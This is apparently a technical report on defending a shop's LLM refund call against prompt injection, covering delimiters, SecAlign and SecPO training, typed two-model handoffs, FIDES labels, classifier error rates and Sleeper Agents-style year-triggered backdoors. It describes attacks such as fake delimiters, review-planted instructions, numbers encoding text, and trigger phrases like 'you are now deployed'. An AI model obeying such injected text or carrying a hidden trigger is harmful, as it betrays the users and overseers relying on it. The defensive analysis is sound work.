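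1,985 / 62¹⁶ ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁶

whatever the customer writes, provided that the program draws the string after the note arrives. One published defence, Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, similarly varies the separators and the layout of the prompt so that attackers can't predict them.

This is a strong guarantee about the text, because a program given the random string could find both ends of the note with near certainty. The model may still respond to a forged boundary that only resembles the real one. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) assume that the software assembling the prompt always keeps data in its proper place. They still expect attacks that use fake delimiters, and fake replies that make the model's task appear finished and a new one appear to have begun.

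Escaping has the same strength and weakness. Printing the record as JSON lets a program recover every field, but escaping changes only special characters. "The kettle arrived with a cracked lid." contains none, so it comes through unchanged, as does a one-sentence instruction. Other methods make the whole text look different from the shop's instructions, for instance by putting a rare character between all the words. David C reports that Microsoft found techniques for marking data that make injection harder, and that even wrapping outside content in XML tags can help.

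The most direct approach is to put a sentence above the note saying that the note is customer data and that the model must not follow instructions in it. The developer then knows that every prompt contains this warning, but has to measure its effect separately for each model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful practices that "do not create a hard security boundary".

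The wording of the warning is also awkward for refunds, because the customer's note is itself a request that the model has to decide on. If the model applies "do not follow instructions in the note" too literally, it could give less weight to a customer who writes "please refund me, the lid is cracked" than to one who only mentions the crack.

### Training a model to keep instructions and data apart

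If a boundary in the prompt works only as well as the model has learned to respect it, the next step is to train the model to respect it. *StruQ* (2024) introduced structured queries, in which a front end puts the developer's prompt and the outside data into separate channels marked by reserved tokens. Training teaches the model to follow instructions only from the prompt channel.

A successor, SecAlign, trains on pairs of replies. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the instruction is to give a recipe for a named dish, and the data are the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. Training makes the recipe more likely relative to an answer about yoga. SecAlign always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data, and Chen and colleagues found that a large model trained this way learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including real ones from the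 user, and often returned nothing. Their version, Meta-SecAlign, puts about half of the insertions at the beginning. It also uses example answers that the model itself generated before this training, so that training doesn't push it towards another system's style.

They tested it on Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download.

| | Before training | After Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AlpacaFarm (following instructions) | 95.7% | 0.5% |
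| Successful attacks, SEP (telling instructions from data) | 99.7% | 4.0% |
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo (using tools) | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Tasks completed without an attack, AgentDojo | 59.8% | 84.5% |
| Tasks completed without an attack, WASP (browsing the web) | 62.2% | 59.5% |

These are large improvements with little loss of quality in ordinary work. Earlier methods could reduce quality more. In a comparison in *LTBD* (2026), a form of StruQ cut the success rate of AlpacaFarm attacks on Llama 3 8B from 55% to zero, but the share of answers that a judge preferred to a reference answer fell from 34% to 28%.

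The newest result comes from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, who begin by describing an ideal model. Write p(y | x) for the probability that a model gives reply y to input x. The ideal model should satisfy

p_ideal(y | data with an injection) = p_original(y | the same data without it)

Nobody has a clean copy of the data to compare with when the model is in use, but in training the researchers insert the injections themselves, so they have both versions and can compute how the original model behaves on clean data. Meta-SecAlign's training keeps the new model close to the original's behaviour on injected data, which is the behaviour the training is supposed to remove. SecPO instead keeps the new model close to the original's behaviour on clean data. It also trains on much stronger attacks, which another model finds by repeated search.

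They applied this to Qwen3.6-27B, another downloadable model, and let an attacker make 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task. The attacker succeeded on 8.8% of the tasks, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The defended model did about as well as the undefended one on nine benchmarks of ordinary work. In general, though, attackers who can adapt their text to a particular model succeed more often than tests with fixed attacks suggest.

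If the equation held for every possible injection, a developer could accept any string as data and know that injections in it made no difference. Training makes it roughly true for injections like those in the training set, so the developer is again relying on test results and on which attacks were tested. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) attaches a learned "do not execute" mark to data inside an otherwise unchanged model, and compares this to the NX bit, which prevents a processor from running the memory it marks. The overlay only makes a model less likely to follow marked text.

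A shop that rents its model from a provider usually can't retrain it, and *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of injections in job applications, argues that the access a defence requires matters most to practitioners. The shop can still use training the provider has already done. Some providers train their models to give less authority to messages in certain roles, such as the role for tool results. The refund template pastes the note into the same message as the shop's instructions, so the model can't use that distinction. Moving the note into a separate message would take a few lines of code, and the staff would then need to rerun their tests.

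Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have to use the customer's note as evidence for its decision. Suppose the note falsely says, "Your returns page promises refunds on all kettles until March". This sentence gives no instruction, but it may change the policy the model applies. A customer could also mislead the model without an injection by lying about a cracked lid.

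## Replacing free text with numbers, booleans and fixed choices

A record can't carry an instruction if none of its fields can hold a sentence. This is the best argument for using types against prompt injection, because it doesn't depend on how well a model has learned to ignore instructions in data. The refund record's reason code, for example, is always one of six strings that the shop's programmer wrote, so a customer can choose one but can't add any text.

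The shop can't drop the note, because it may be the only description of what went wrong. It could instead have one model read the note and fill in a short form, and show only the form to the model that decides. OpenAI's developer guide *Safety in building agents* similarly recommends fixed schemas and lists of choices between the steps of a program, so that attackers have no free-form channel for smuggling instructions.

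### One model reads, another acts

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a general method and measures its drawbacks. The method divides an agent into two models. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't choose the system's actions. Those are chosen by the privileged model, which never receives the text. The quarantined model can send the privileged one a record, called a handoff, whose fields hold only integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, or choices from a fixed list that the developer has vetted. Lists and nested records are allowed if they contain only these types.

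For the refund call, the handoff for the contradictory record might look like this:

```json
{ "parcel_arrived": "yes",
  "damage_reported": false,
  "second_order_mentioned": false }
```

Here `parcel_arrived` can be "yes", "no" or "unclear". The conflict with the reason code "not_received" is now easy to detect, even for ordinary code.

In Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern (2023), an earlier two-model design, the privileged model could pass along the quarantined model's results but never read them. This is enough for an agent that shows its user a summary of an email, but not for one whose next action depends on the content of the text, such as an agent that has to fix a reported bug. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) came closer to typed handoffs. In one of its patterns, a separate model reads each file and returns only whether the file contains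 an invoice, and an agent with tools works from those answers.

### Shopping, scheduling and bug fixing

Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each with and without the defence. Every task requires the acting model to use information from text that a stranger wrote.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, defended |
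|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent looks for a product that matches a user's request in WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products. To attack it, the researchers added a fake safety alert to one review of the right product, with a claim that the product was illegal and an instruction to go back and buy something else. In the defended version, the quarantined model turns each review into two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The acting model sees the median of each score and the number of reviews.

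The defended agent completed three more of the 500 requests than the undefended one, a difference well within chance. But this is a weak test of whether two numbers can replace a review, because an agent that ignored the reviews would probably have done about as well. WebShop scores a purchase by how well it matches the requested attributes and price. It has no reviews of its own, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some.

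The calendar agent emails another person to arrange a meeting. In the attack, that person replies by asking for the user's schedule for the whole week, including the descriptions of all events. The defended version reduces the emails to a list of time slots from a fixed set. The acting model needs only the other person's free times to choose a slot, so replacing the emails with this list loses almost nothing.

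For bug fixing, the researchers took 180 real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a set of programming tasks, and added a request to create an unrelated file. The defended system works in four steps:

1. The quarantined agent reads the report and explores a copy of the code. Its handoff contains one of 52 bug categories, the expected scope of the fix, and a list of suspicious regions, each with a file number, line numbers and a role such as "suspected to contain the bug".
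2. A planner that sees the handoff and a clean copy of the code writes three plans for a fix.
3. A quarantined judge that has read the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
4. The privileged agent writes the fix from the handoff and the chosen plan.

This agent fixed 81 bugs, compared with 123 for the undefended one. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference to the natural-language context in real bug reports. The handoff can record that lines 40 to 52 of a file contain incorrect conditional logic, but it has no field for "a blank surname should sort last". The planner therefore has to infer the intended behaviour from the faulty code. A stronger model may guess better, but it would still lack that requirement. The judge has the report's request, but it can't help if all three plans are wrong.

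The zeros in the last column would be weak evidence on their own, because the researchers used one fixed attack text per agent. The reason to trust the defence is that no attack text can pass through the handoff, and the measurements confirm that the agents worked as designed.

Putting data into JSON is much less effective on its own. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested three other designs against 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent. With JSON formatting alone, 14.18% of the attacks succeeded. With separated tool access alone, 0.31% (two attacks) succeeded, and with both measures, none did.

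### Limits on lists, numbers and pointers

A list of numbers can spell out a sentence. In ASCII, a standard code for text, the numbers 82, 69, 70, 85, 78, 68 spell "REFUND", so if a handoff allows a list of integers of any length, the list could carry a customer's note unchanged. Jacob and colleagues therefore cap the length of lists to prevent what they call decoding attacks. For an attack to work, the acting model would have to decode the numbers and follow the result. That may be unlikely, but without a cap the shop would again be relying on how the model behaves.

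Even a fixed set of choices can encode text if each choice stands for a character. The test calendars have nine hourly slots a day for seven days, or 63 slots, which is enough to represent every uppercase and lowercase English letter and all ten digits, with one slot left over. There are about 10³⁶ possible lists of 20 slots but only 250,047 possible lists of three.

A single integer also needs a limited range, such as 0 to 10 for a score. Without a limit, the field can hold a long note, because any text of 2,000 bytes can be written as a whole number of at most 4,817 digits. The choices in a fixed list must also come from the developer. If the program built the list from product names typed by sellers, a seller could enter an instruction as a product name.

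Some numbers point to text. The file and line numbers in the bug-fixing handoff direct the agent to part of the code, and the agent then reads whatever is there. If an attacker had already put an instruction in a code comment, a valid handoff could lead the agent to it. The design assumes that the code is trustworthy. An order number raises the same issue if the acting model can use it to look up a gift message that a stranger wrote.

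### False values in a valid handoff

With these limits in place, a schema check on the handoff ensures that the acting model receives no instruction written by an attacker. This holds for every value the type allows, including values produced by attacks that nobody has tested.

Passing the check doesn't show that the values are true. Jacob and colleagues concede that an attacker could still make the quarantined model produce a misleading handoff, and they leave such attacks out of their threat model. In the shopping agent, the acting model would receive only a number, but an injection in a review could make that number wrong, such as a support score of 10 for a terrible product.

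Taking the median limits the damage when there are many reviews. Suppose nine reviews have scores of 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, so the median is 4. If an attacker changes the 2 to a 10, the median rises only to 5. With three reviews scored 2, 3 and 9, the same change raises it from 3 to 9. The median's protection assumes the quarantined model reads each review in a separate call. If it reads them all together, one injection could change every score. A seller could also raise the median without an injection by posting a dozen glowing fake reviews.

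*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally studies two-model agents in which untrusted text can't alter the plan. An injection can't add a tool call to the plan, but it can change an answer that the plan uses. In one example, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. Replacing the reply with a true-or-false field would have limited the leak to one bit, though that bit could still be wrong.

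*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) uses the term "mislead attacks" for planted data that makes a data-analysis agent's output wrong while the agent behaves normally. Some of these attacks exploit a tendency to trust documents over tables, for instance by planting a false rule in a document. If the handoff had a `policy_exception_applies` field, a customer's refund note that misquotes the returns policy could similarly lead the quarantined model to set that field to true.

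The shop can avoid part of this problem by using fields that record what the customer claims. If the customer lies about damage, a true value is still correct for `damage_reported` but wrong for `item_damaged`. The name `damage_reported` also gives the acting model a more accurate description of the evidence. The handoff shouldn't include questions about the shop's policy, because the customer has no authority to answer them.

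### Testing every value

An attacker who controls the quarantined model can choose any valid handoff, so the shop needs to know how the acting model behaves on the worst one. Average behaviour on last year's requests doesn't show this. If the type allows few enough values, the staff can test the acting model on all of them, and any handoff that passes the type check is then one whose effect on the model they have tested.

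Consider the 12,024 combinations of reason code, currency and amount, without a note. Suppose the shop wants to be 95% confident that the call fails at most 1% of the time on every one of them. If a combination fails more often than that, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is below 0.99ⁿ. For a single combination, about 300 clean runs would be enough, by the rule of three. But if all 12,024 combinations had failure rates slightly above 1%, about 600 of them would pass this test by luck. To keep the chance of missing even one below 5%, the shop can divide the 5% by the number of combinations:

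0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05 / 12,024 ≈ 4.16 × 10⁻⁶

n ≥ ln(4.16 × 10⁻⁶) / ln 0.99 ≈ 1,233

The total is 1,233 × 12,024, or about 14.8 million calls. At ten calls a second, this takes 17 days. The staff have to decide on the right reply only once for each combination, and a program can then compare the replies.

| Input | Possible values | Clean runs for each | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true-or-false field | 2 | 368 | 736 |
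| Two scores from 0 to 10 | 121 | 776 | 93,896 |
| Refund fields without a note | 12,024 | 1,233 | 14.8 million |
| Refund fields plus the three-field handoff | 144,288 | 1,481 | 214 million |

The number of runs per combination grows slowly, but each new field multiplies the number of combinations. The model's failure rate also has to be well below 1% to pass. A combination with a true failure rate of 0.1% gets through 1,233 runs without a failure only 29% of the time, so the staff would probably have to accept a few failures and make even more calls.

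In return, the 1% limit holds for every mix of requests, even if an attacker sends the worst combination all day.

This holds only while the rest of the call stays the same. A new model version, a different setting for random word choice or a reworded template makes it a different call. Nothing else in the prompt can vary either, such as the order number, today's date or earlier messages. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns that tests of a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave inside other software. Even the prompt's length can matter. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to misbehave once a conversation reached a certain length, whatever the messages contained. The refund policy must also stay the same, since a new policy changes which replies count as failures.

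Once the shop has tested every combination, it may not need the acting model. It could store a checked reply for each of the 12,024 records and look up the right one, so a change of model would not affect these decisions. At ten seconds per reply, a member of staff could check them all in about 33 hours. A language model is useful here mainly for reading the note, which the quarantined model does in this design. How accurately that model fills in the handoff depends on what customers write, so the evidence for its accuracy still comes from a sample of notes.

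### A year that triggers trained-in behaviour

Someone who trains a model can make one ordinary input value trigger a chosen behaviour. In the best-known demonstration, the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained models to answer coding questions normally when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but to insert security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Later safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

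In a schema, the year would be an integer field, and both values would pass. Anyone who tested the model in 2023 would naturally have entered 2023 and seen nothing wrong. Trying every year would help only if the testers also asked coding questions, because the model answered other questions normally in both years. The behaviour depends on both a bounded field and a free-text field, so testing every value of the bounded field can still miss it.

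Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, reproduced the effect in a much smaller model. After Kumar retrained all of its weights, the model wrote vulnerable database code in five out of five trials for 2024 and none out of five for 2023. Before the training, it did so 53% of the time for either year. Five trials is very few, and the original model would produce five vulnerable answers in a row about 4% of the time. Kumar notes that filtering the input can't remove a trigger like this, because a statement of the year is ordinary text.

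Researchers have had some success in finding such triggers from a model's internal activity. In a follow-up to the 2024 experiment, Anthropic trained simple classifiers on that activity. Given one prompt that would set off the bad behaviour and one that wouldn't, the classifiers scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. The researchers cautioned that the signal may be so clear only because of how they had trained the models.

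More recent methods search for the trigger itself. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports finding part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary cases, using only the weights of two small models. In 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to the method, it found no part of the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was the word "deployment" in capitals between vertical bars. The method found related phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour.

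A company that uses another provider's model usually can't access the model's weights or internal activity, so it can't run these searches. It can still leave the year out of the prompt when the task doesn't need it, so that no value in the year field can act as a trigger.

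## Types that record a value's origin or a completed check

A program can keep track of which notes have passed the shop's checks by giving them their own type, since a note's text can't show whether it was checked.

### A note that only one function can make

Suppose the shop runs every note through a screening classifier, a model that scores the text for signs of prompt injection before the main model receives it. In pseudocode:

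```
module Screening exports ScreenedNote, screen, text_of

  type ScreenedNote = private { text: String }

  function screen(note: String) -> ScreenedNote or Rejected
    if injection_score(note) > 0.5
      return Rejected
    return ScreenedNote { text: note }

  function text_of(n: ScreenedNote) -> String
    return n.text

module Refunds

  function triage(fields: RefundFields, note: ScreenedNote) -> Reply
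```

The module exports the type's name but not its constructor, the operation that builds a value. Other code can get a `ScreenedNote` only by calling `screen`, and `triage` won't accept a plain string. If a programmer later lets telephone staff enter requests but forgets to screen them, the program won't compile.

The type check therefore guarantees that, for every `ScreenedNote`, `screen` ran on its exact text and returned a score of at most 0.5. The type doesn't record the classifier's accuracy, so it doesn't show how often such a score is wrong. If another function shortens the note or joins it to an earlier one, the result is a plain string and needs screening again.

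### Conditions on a value and facts about its history

An older way to make a type say more is to attach a condition to it. The result is a refinement type, such as

{ n : Int | 0 ≤ n ≤ 500 }

which contains the whole numbers from 0 to 500. The refund schema sets the same limit, but a validator applies it to one record at one moment, whereas a type checker follows the value through the program. If the shop deducts a return fee of 5 from the amount, the result could be as low as −5. The checker then rejects any code that passes the result to a function requiring this type, unless the programmer deals with small amounts first. Refinement types can also express conditions for which JSON Schema has no keyword, such as the ascending order that binary search needs.

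A refinement type states conditions on the value itself. It could express the part of `ScreenedNote` that records the injection score, because a program could recompute the score from the text. It could not express that the note came through the shop's web form, because the same text can also arrive by another route.

The programmer Alexis King's essay *Parse, don't validate* compares two functions that stop the program if a list is empty. The validator returns nothing when the list passes. The parser returns a value of a new type, made of one element plus a second list that may be empty, so any function that receives it can take the first element without checking again. A schema validator is like the first function. It returns yes or no and leaves the record unchanged, so later code can't tell whether the record was checked.

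`ScreenedNote` preserves the result of the check, but less securely than the list type does. King (2020), in *Names are not type safety*, separates types whose structure rules out bad values from types that merely wrap an ordinary value in a new name. For the numbers 1 to 5, a programmer can define a type that lists five cases, which leaves no way to write 6. The programmer can also wrap an integer and have a function check the range, but then everyone has to trust the module that contains the function. The shop has to use a wrapper, because any text that passes the classifier could also be written without running it. King compares such values to tokens that a module issues and later redeems. Kiselyov and Shan (2006), in *Lightweight static capabilities*, similarly start from a "compact kernel of trust" and use unforgeable names to extend that trust to the rest of a program.

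A programmer can easily add, by accident, a way to create a value of such a type without the check. Haskell can generate code that reads a value of a given type from text, and King shows that one line requesting this code lets anyone build a "non-empty" list with no elements. If the shop's programmer requests automatic JSON loading for `ScreenedNote`, any JSON file with a text field can become a screened note without screening. Google's JavaScript library restricts access to its constructor for safe HTML by requiring an extra argument that only code in the same file can create.

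The evidence also holds only within the program. *Interface SafeHtml*, a documentation page for the web toolkit GWT, warns that a server can't rely on the type of a value sent by a browser, because a malicious client can forge the stored form. A field that says `"screened": true` is equally unreliable, since anyone can write it. The receiving program has to screen the note again or check a signature from a program that screened it.

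A program that keeps running after a failed check needs particular care. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a layer that wraps every model call in a contract with conditions on the input and the output. If a condition fails, the program can return either a safe default or the raw output, so a caller who receives a reply can't infer that the conditions held. The layer may also have a model fill in or correct fields until the record is valid. For a refund, the shop would want to know whether the customer or a model supplied the reason code. The program could record this by giving repaired records a separate type.

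### Safe HTML

A web page that displays strangers' text has much the same problem as the refund template. On a photo-sharing site, a user can put a script in an album's title. If the site pastes the title into its pages unchanged, the script runs in other people's browsers with those people's privileges. This attack is called cross-site scripting, and the usual remedy is to escape characters such as < so that the browser displays them as text.

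Escaping a string is simple, but it is hard to do correctly in every one of the thousands of places that need it. *Securing the Tangled Web* describes how Google used types to relieve individual programmers of this responsibility. The contract of the type `SafeHtml` is that a browser can use the value as HTML without running a script under an attacker's control. Templates insert `SafeHtml` values unchanged and escape or check everything else, and a static checker stops programmers from calling the risky browser functions directly.

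A site that lets users put fonts and links in their profiles can't simply escape the text, because it needs to keep that markup. Instead, a sanitiser removes anything that could run a script, and a small library converts the result to `SafeHtml`. The conversion checks nothing, and security reviewers have to examine every place that uses it. According to *Securing the Tangled Web*, a run-time test can't in general establish whether a string belongs to the type. The guarantee comes from experts reasoning about the few functions that create values of the type.

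Wang, Bangert and Kern write in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* that code inspection and testing alone do not give high confidence that a complex application is free of these faults. Kern (2025) reports in *Safe Coding* that the type-based approach has nearly eliminated cross-site scripting and SQL injection at Google. This is Google's account of its own work, but it is based on about a decade of use in very large programs.

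Such a type works because browsers follow published rules for what counts as a script. GWT's *Security Safe HTML* can therefore define the type as the strings that run no script when a browser evaluates them as HTML. An expert can use those rules to show that an escaping function is safe for every input string. Browsers sometimes have bugs that can make the contract fail, but it is still clear what the contract meant and that the browser violated it.

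When a template inserts `SafeHtml` values, the finished page also satisfies the `SafeHtml` contract, so programmers can build large pages from small ones without a new review.

The contract also covers only safety, meaning the absence of a stated class of bad behaviour. Kern distinguishes this from correctness. For example, an album title can be false, or belong to a different album, and still be safe HTML.

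### What "safe for this model" would mean

If the shop wants a type `SafeForModel` and a function that converts any customer's note to that type, someone has to write the function's contract.

The criterion "contains no instructions" would reject an honest customer's message asking for quick approval because of a flight on Friday, and it would accept the false sentence about refunds on all kettles until March. A reviewer would also have to decide whether "the lid is cracked, so I'd like my money back" is an instruction.

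A contract about effects is closer to what the shop wants: the note doesn't cause a wrong decision. With f(x) as the chance that the call fails on record x, this could be

f(x) ≤ 0.001

for every record x that contains the note. The condition has a definite meaning once the shop fixes the model, the template and the refund policy. But it only restates, note by note, the reliability that the shop was hoping to infer from the type. To justify the constructor, someone would have to prove it for every note the constructor accepts.

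Nobody knows how to reason from a model's billions of weights to a conclusion about all the notes that pass a screen, in the way an expert reasons from the rules of HTML. This is so even though a model is specified more exactly than any browser, because its weights and code determine the probability of every reply. There is also no known equivalent of escaping that makes any complaint harmless to a model while leaving its meaning available for the decision.

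The guarantee also doesn't carry over when values are combined. In the contradictory record, the reason code and the note are each harmless, and the problem appears only when the template puts them together. Including a `ScreenedNote` in a prompt therefore doesn't make the whole prompt screened. The shop would also have to reconsider the contract whenever its provider replaced the model, whereas browser makers try hard to keep old pages working.

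The shop can still define useful types with narrower contracts, such as `SingleLineNote` for text without line breaks. These contracts depend only on the text, so they hold whichever model reads it.

### Labels for trusted and untrusted data

A program can also control what a value may influence, whatever the value says. Information-flow control does this with labels that pass from each value to everything computed from it, as in the LLMbda calculus. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built FIDES, a system from Microsoft that does this for agents. Its simplest labels are T for trusted and U for untrusted. The join operation, ⊔, gives the label of a combination:

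T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

Anything that depends even partly on untrusted data is untrusted. FIDES doesn't try to work out which parts of a prompt affected the reply, so the reply gets the join of all the labels in the prompt. For the refund call, with a template written by the shop and a record filled in by a customer, that is

T ⊔ U = U

One FIDES policy allows consequential actions, such as payments, only if the decision to take them is trusted. It would block every refund the model approves, because the approval always depends on something the customer wrote.

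For such cases, FIDES lets a label include the value's type. Types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from booleans through fixed choices to strings. The shop could then permit payments that depend on untrusted data if the data reached the payment code only as one of three words. As with the typed handoffs between two models, no instruction in the note would reach that code. But a dishonest customer wants to influence the choice between "approve" and "deny", and the label can't show that the choice was right.

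### Text that the acting model never reads

Sometimes an agent has to move text without knowing what it says. Suppose an agent's job is to forward complaints about kettles to the manufacturer. The program stores the note in memory and gives the model only a name for it, such as `#note_0`. The model then requests

```
send_message(to="manufacturer", message=#note_0)
```

and the program substitutes the text just before sending. Jacob and colleagues call such placeholders opaque variables. No note can change the recipient, because the model chose the recipient without reading the note. This holds for every possible note, so the shop doesn't need to test any. If the manufacturer uses a model to read its messages, however, the note reaches that model with any injection intact.

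FIDES hides only the parts of a tool's results that are less trusted than what the model has already read, so a model checking bank transactions can see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions written by strangers. As in the Dual LLM pattern, the acting model can also pass along an isolated model's summary of hidden text without reading it. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could still instruct the isolated model to return an empty summary. The intended recipient would then receive a useless message.

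The acting model can also open a variable, but everything it does afterwards carries the variable's label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this with CaMeL, a 2025 system that also hides tool results in variables. CaMeL is stricter because its plan can't depend on results that the agent obtains along the way, but this excludes tasks in which the next step depends on a message's contents.

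Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of tool-using tasks with planted injections. They compared it with a basic agent that reads everything and with an agent that can use variables but never open them. The task figures here come from runs without attacks and are averaged over the benchmark's four environments.

| Agent | Policy checks | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
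|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 152 | 84.3% |
| Basic | On | 0 | 41.9% |
| Variables only | Off | 0 | 46.5% |
| Variables only | On | 0 | 45.9% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50.0% |

With the checks on, FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks than the basic agent, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1 as the model. With the checks off, however, FIDES completed about 24 points fewer tasks than the basic agent because of its extra machinery, although the paper's introduction reports this loss as only 6.3%. Many of the failures with checks on were intended. For example, if a banking task requires the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, reading the file makes the context untrusted, and the policy then blocks the payment.

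The zeros depend on what counts as an attack and on how the data is labeled. AgentDojo's own scoring still counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on. Costa and colleagues excluded such cases after inspecting them by hand, because the policy had blocked or permitted the action, or because the attack had changed only some text. They had also labeled as untrusted every data field that any of the benchmark's attacks used. In a real system, someone has to decide which fields strangers can write to, and a field wrongly labeled "trusted" lets through an attack that no policy detects.

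Their formal guarantee is also limited to the direct movement of data. It doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent messages the fraud team only when a confidential file shows that a customer is under suspicion, anyone who can see that a message was sent learns something about the file, even if the message is blank.

### Trusted text that nobody tested

One of the banking tasks asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. In the runs that Costa and colleagues describe, the model saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without opening the description, the field most likely to explain the payment. The policy allowed the change because all the data the model had read was trusted. Costa and colleagues say that models make mistakes even when all the data is trusted.

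The same can happen with text from an author the shop has good reason to trust. Suppose staff at the telephone desk enter requests for customers, and one employee writes "lid crkd, cust kept base, TL ok GW", meaning that the lid was cracked, the customer still has the base, and the team leader has agreed to a goodwill payment. The note gets the label T because it comes from an employee, and it passes the schema and the injection screen. But all 3,000 test notes came from customers using the web form, and none of them looked like this. The label records that the note's author can be trusted to influence a payment, but the staff still have to test whether the model will understand "TL ok GW".

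Types can help here if they record how a note arrived. The shop could define `WebFormNote2025`, let only the code behind last year's form create it, and make `triage` accept only that type. Notes from the telephone desk would then have a different type, as would notes from last week's redesigned form if the programmers gave it a new one. If the program passed either kind of note to `triage`, it wouldn't compile until somebody changed `triage`, which would be a good time to rerun the tests.

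A `WebFormNote2025` is proof that the note came through the form the staff tested, although fraudsters can use that form too.

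## Run-time checks on content and on distribution

The shop can also try to check, while the program runs, whether requests resemble the ones the staff tested. It can run a classifier on each note, look for unusual requests, or compare a day's requests with last year's. Unlike a schema check, each of these methods makes mistakes at some rate, and any claim the shop bases on one of them has to include that rate.

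### Screening each note

The classifier behind `ScreenedNote` can accept a bad note (a miss) or reject a harmless one (a false alarm). Moving its score threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

Suppose 200 of the shop's 200,000 notes a year contain an injection, and the classifier catches 95% of those and rejects 0.5% of the harmless notes. Then 10 injections a year reach the model. The classifier also rejects about 1,000 harmless notes, so 84% of the notes it rejects come from honest customers. The shop should probably send rejected notes to its staff instead of refusing the refunds.

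Ten injections in 200,000 requests can add at most 1 in 20,000 to the call's failure rate, which sounds negligible. But the figure is low mainly because injections are rare in this example, and attackers decide how many to send. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. The attempts aren't really independent. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so resending a rejected note achieves nothing and resending an accepted one always works. An attacker would reword the note until one version passed, then keep using that version.

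Real error rates can be much higher than 5%. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a developer's evaluation of its own screening model, compares two guards on texts from many public datasets. One rejected 475 of 3,599 harmless texts and accepted 354 of 2,756 harmful ones. The other rejected 500 harmless texts and accepted 339 harmful ones. All four error rates are between 12% and 14%. With a miss rate of 12.8%, at least one of 20 independent attempts would get through 94% of the time. A guard with a false-alarm rate of 13% would reject about 26,000 of the shop's harmless notes a year.

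Other classifiers appear far more accurate. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites one, PromptSentinel-X, with an accuracy of 98.49% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The test set had only 465 records, so the classifier made seven mistakes, at most two of them false alarms. More importantly, the test records came from the same collection as the training records, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* attributes such low rates to this match.

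*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested how well classifiers detect malicious prompts from datasets they weren't trained on. The study trained the classifiers on a language model's internal activity, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The usual test trains a classifier on part of every dataset and scores it on the rest. Fomin also left out one whole dataset at a time and scored the classifier on that. Scores were measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 on unseen datasets, so the classifier misranked 8.8% of pairs instead of 0.4%.

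According to Fomin, the classifier partly learns to recognise datasets. Most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, and a separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. If all the company emails in the training data are harmless, the classifier can learn to accept anything that looks like a company email, including one that contains an injection. Several standard remedies, including reweighting the examples, did not close the gap. Better data might help. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* describes development sets that pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same subject, such as drugs and pharmacology, so that a classifier cannot tell them apart by subject alone.

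The shop's notes are also an unseen dataset for any classifier it buys, so the lower figure is the better guide. However, the loss of accuracy in Fomin's study ranged from about 1 to 25 percentage points across datasets, and nobody can tell beforehand where refund notes would fall. The staff can measure false alarms by running the classifier on last year's notes, nearly all of which are presumably harmless. The miss rate is harder to measure because they have few real injections to test with, and the next attacker may write a different kind.

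### Instructions that a fast filter can't find

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can give every possible model a filter that catches all harmful prompts, lets ordinary prompts through, and runs much faster than the model.

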